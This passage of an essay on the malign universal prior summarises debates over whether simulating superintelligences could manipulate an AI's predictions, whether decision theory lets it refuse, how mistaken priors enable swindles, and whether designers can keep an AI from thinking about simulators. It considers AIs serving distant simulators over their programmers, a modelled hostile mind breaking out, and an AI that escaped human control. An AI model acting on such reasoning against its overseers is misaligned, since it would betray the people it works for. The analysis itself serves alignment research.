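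The optimist replies that an agent's model of the world includes a rough model of the agent itself. In Newcomb's problem, for example, an LDT agent can be nearly certain that the predictor hasn't predicted that it will take both boxes. The optimist then puts the claim in symbols. Let O be everything agent A has observed, q the real world, and q_M the world in which a manipulator M has simulated those observations. M is malign if

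p(q | O) < p(q_M | O).

Now let L be the supposition that A's decisions take no account of M's simulation. M would gain nothing by simulating A, so

p(q_M | O, L) = 0 < p(q | O, L).

The critic doesn't see which fact in the agent's model L is supposed to change. The optimist concedes that nobody has formalised this kind of supposition. Critics find the same gap in functional decision theory.

The optimist's argument works if M's decision depends on A's policy and A knows that it does. A can't change the length of Adversaria's program, so Adversaria has the same weight in the universal prior whatever A decides. But A hasn't run that program to the end, so A can still use its own policy to work out whether the inhabitants of Adversaria would simulate it.

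A probability of zero is too optimistic, though. Suppose the simulated worlds have 999 times the weight of the real one. Simulators who want influence and forecast perfectly account for 990 of those 999 parts, and a policy of refusal removes that weight. The other nine parts belong to simulators who forecast badly or run the worlds for some other reason. An agent that refuses would still have a credence of 0.9 that it is simulated.

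The critic's argument is stronger if the agent doesn't know where its expectations come from. The critic imagines an agent whose black-box model of the world suddenly starts to predict terrible results for most of its available actions. This agent can't tell whether it is facing a threat or an ordinary danger, so LDT gives it no reason to refuse.

Some AIs would have no reason to refuse the simulators even if they understood them perfectly. If Matolcsi's Oracle and others like it ignored simulators, nobody would bother to simulate them for influence, and their predictions would be accurate. If they all deferred, there would be many simulations, and their predictions would be accurate in nearly all of them. An Oracle that cares only about accuracy does well either way. Yudkowsky's AI can likewise serve whoever caused its keystrokes, whether that is a programmer or a distant superintelligence.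 The humans lose in both cases, but the AI doesn't, and refusing would protect only what the AI itself values.

### Correct and mistaken priors

An AI with a correct prior may have good reason to believe it is simulated. A participant in the discussion of *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* imagines that aliens have probably made copies of him that are about to see something completely different from what he would see on Earth. He thinks he would then be entirely rational to take seriously the possibility that he isn't on Earth.

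If the prior is correct, an offer from Adversaria is a real trade. If Adversaria has 1,024 times the weight of Predictoria, an AI that gives up all of Predictoria for 1 per cent of Adversaria gains about ten times as much as it loses.

If the AI's prior is mistaken, the simulators can use the mistake to swindle it. Suppose the two universes should have equal weight, but the AI's prior favours Adversaria by ten bits, a factor of 1,024, as in the example of the robot's sensor. The simulators have a better prior and know about the mistake. They offer the AI 0.1 per cent of their universe, which it values at 1.024 times the whole of its own. It therefore accepts, giving up its whole universe for a thousandth of one that should have the same weight.

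The commenter on Wyeth's post who drew this distinction thinks the danger applies to any mistaken prior. For instance, an AI that gives too much weight to complicated universes could fall victim to a civilisation in one of them. Another participant replies that this worry is mostly wrong, because the obstacles facing Adversaria would also hinder many other would-be swindlers.

Changing the AI's decision theory doesn't prevent the swindle. A CDT agent accepts because it is too confident that it is in a simulation whose makers will reward it. An LDT agent, which refuses threats but takes good offers, accepts because it overestimates what its policy will gain in Adversaria.

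A mistaken prior can also make an LDT agent give in to threats it should refuse. Suppose some simulators punish every AI that refuses by taking ten planets from it, whatever they expect it to do. If their worlds should have a thousandth of the real world's weight, a policy of refusing loses 0.01 planets and saves one. If the AI gives those worlds 1,024 times too much weight, refusing seems to lose more than ten planets, so the AI gives in.

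The commenter who described the swindle later doubted that it would work on a real AI. In the commenter's view, the first superintelligences will rely on rough common sense, as people do, and will think about cases like these before they adopt a formal method of reasoning. That would help only if they found the mistake before making an irreversible decision.

### Keeping the AI from thinking about simulators

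Arbital advises designers to keep the first advanced AI from thinking about distant superintelligences, and not only because of blackmail and hacked beliefs. An AI that models a hostile superintelligence in enough detail might in effect be running one, which could break out. An AI that models an alien civilisation might also create conscious beings and mistreat them. No known task requires an AI to take these risks, unless its makers want it to act without human direction.

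The rule would be hard to enforce because a capable AI would normally arrive at the subject by itself. For example, if it wondered why humans have seen no sign of aliens, it would naturally consider what advanced civilisations do. The designers would have to remove its incentive to think about such things, which would keep it from investigating a question of fact. Even that might not be enough if the AI's predictions came from a black box, which could give weight to simulated worlds without producing any thought that the designers would recognise as about aliens.

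A commenter on the Arbital page thinks the danger of modelling a hostile superintelligence is a low priority. It would matter only if speculating about aliens were a much better way to develop a powerful AI than existing methods, which would require AI development to be extremely slow. An AI with so much computing power would also be thinking about how to think, so its designers would have to make sure it could judge its own robustness accurately, whether or not it ever thought about aliens. The commenter adds that other AI researchers may stop listening to safety researchers who raise crazy-sounding ideas without very solid arguments.

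The reply describes an AI that is capable enough to be extremely dangerous but does only a fraction of what it could, because its makers have limited its preferences. If this AI thinks deeply about a hostile superintelligence, it may end up containing a smaller mind without those limits. The reply concedes that this isn't one of the first dangers to explain to people who already struggle to take the subject seriously.

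A rule against thinking about simulators would also prevent the AI from responding to Matolcsi's offer. If it escaped human control, it would never consider that a distant civilisation might reward it for sparing the planet.
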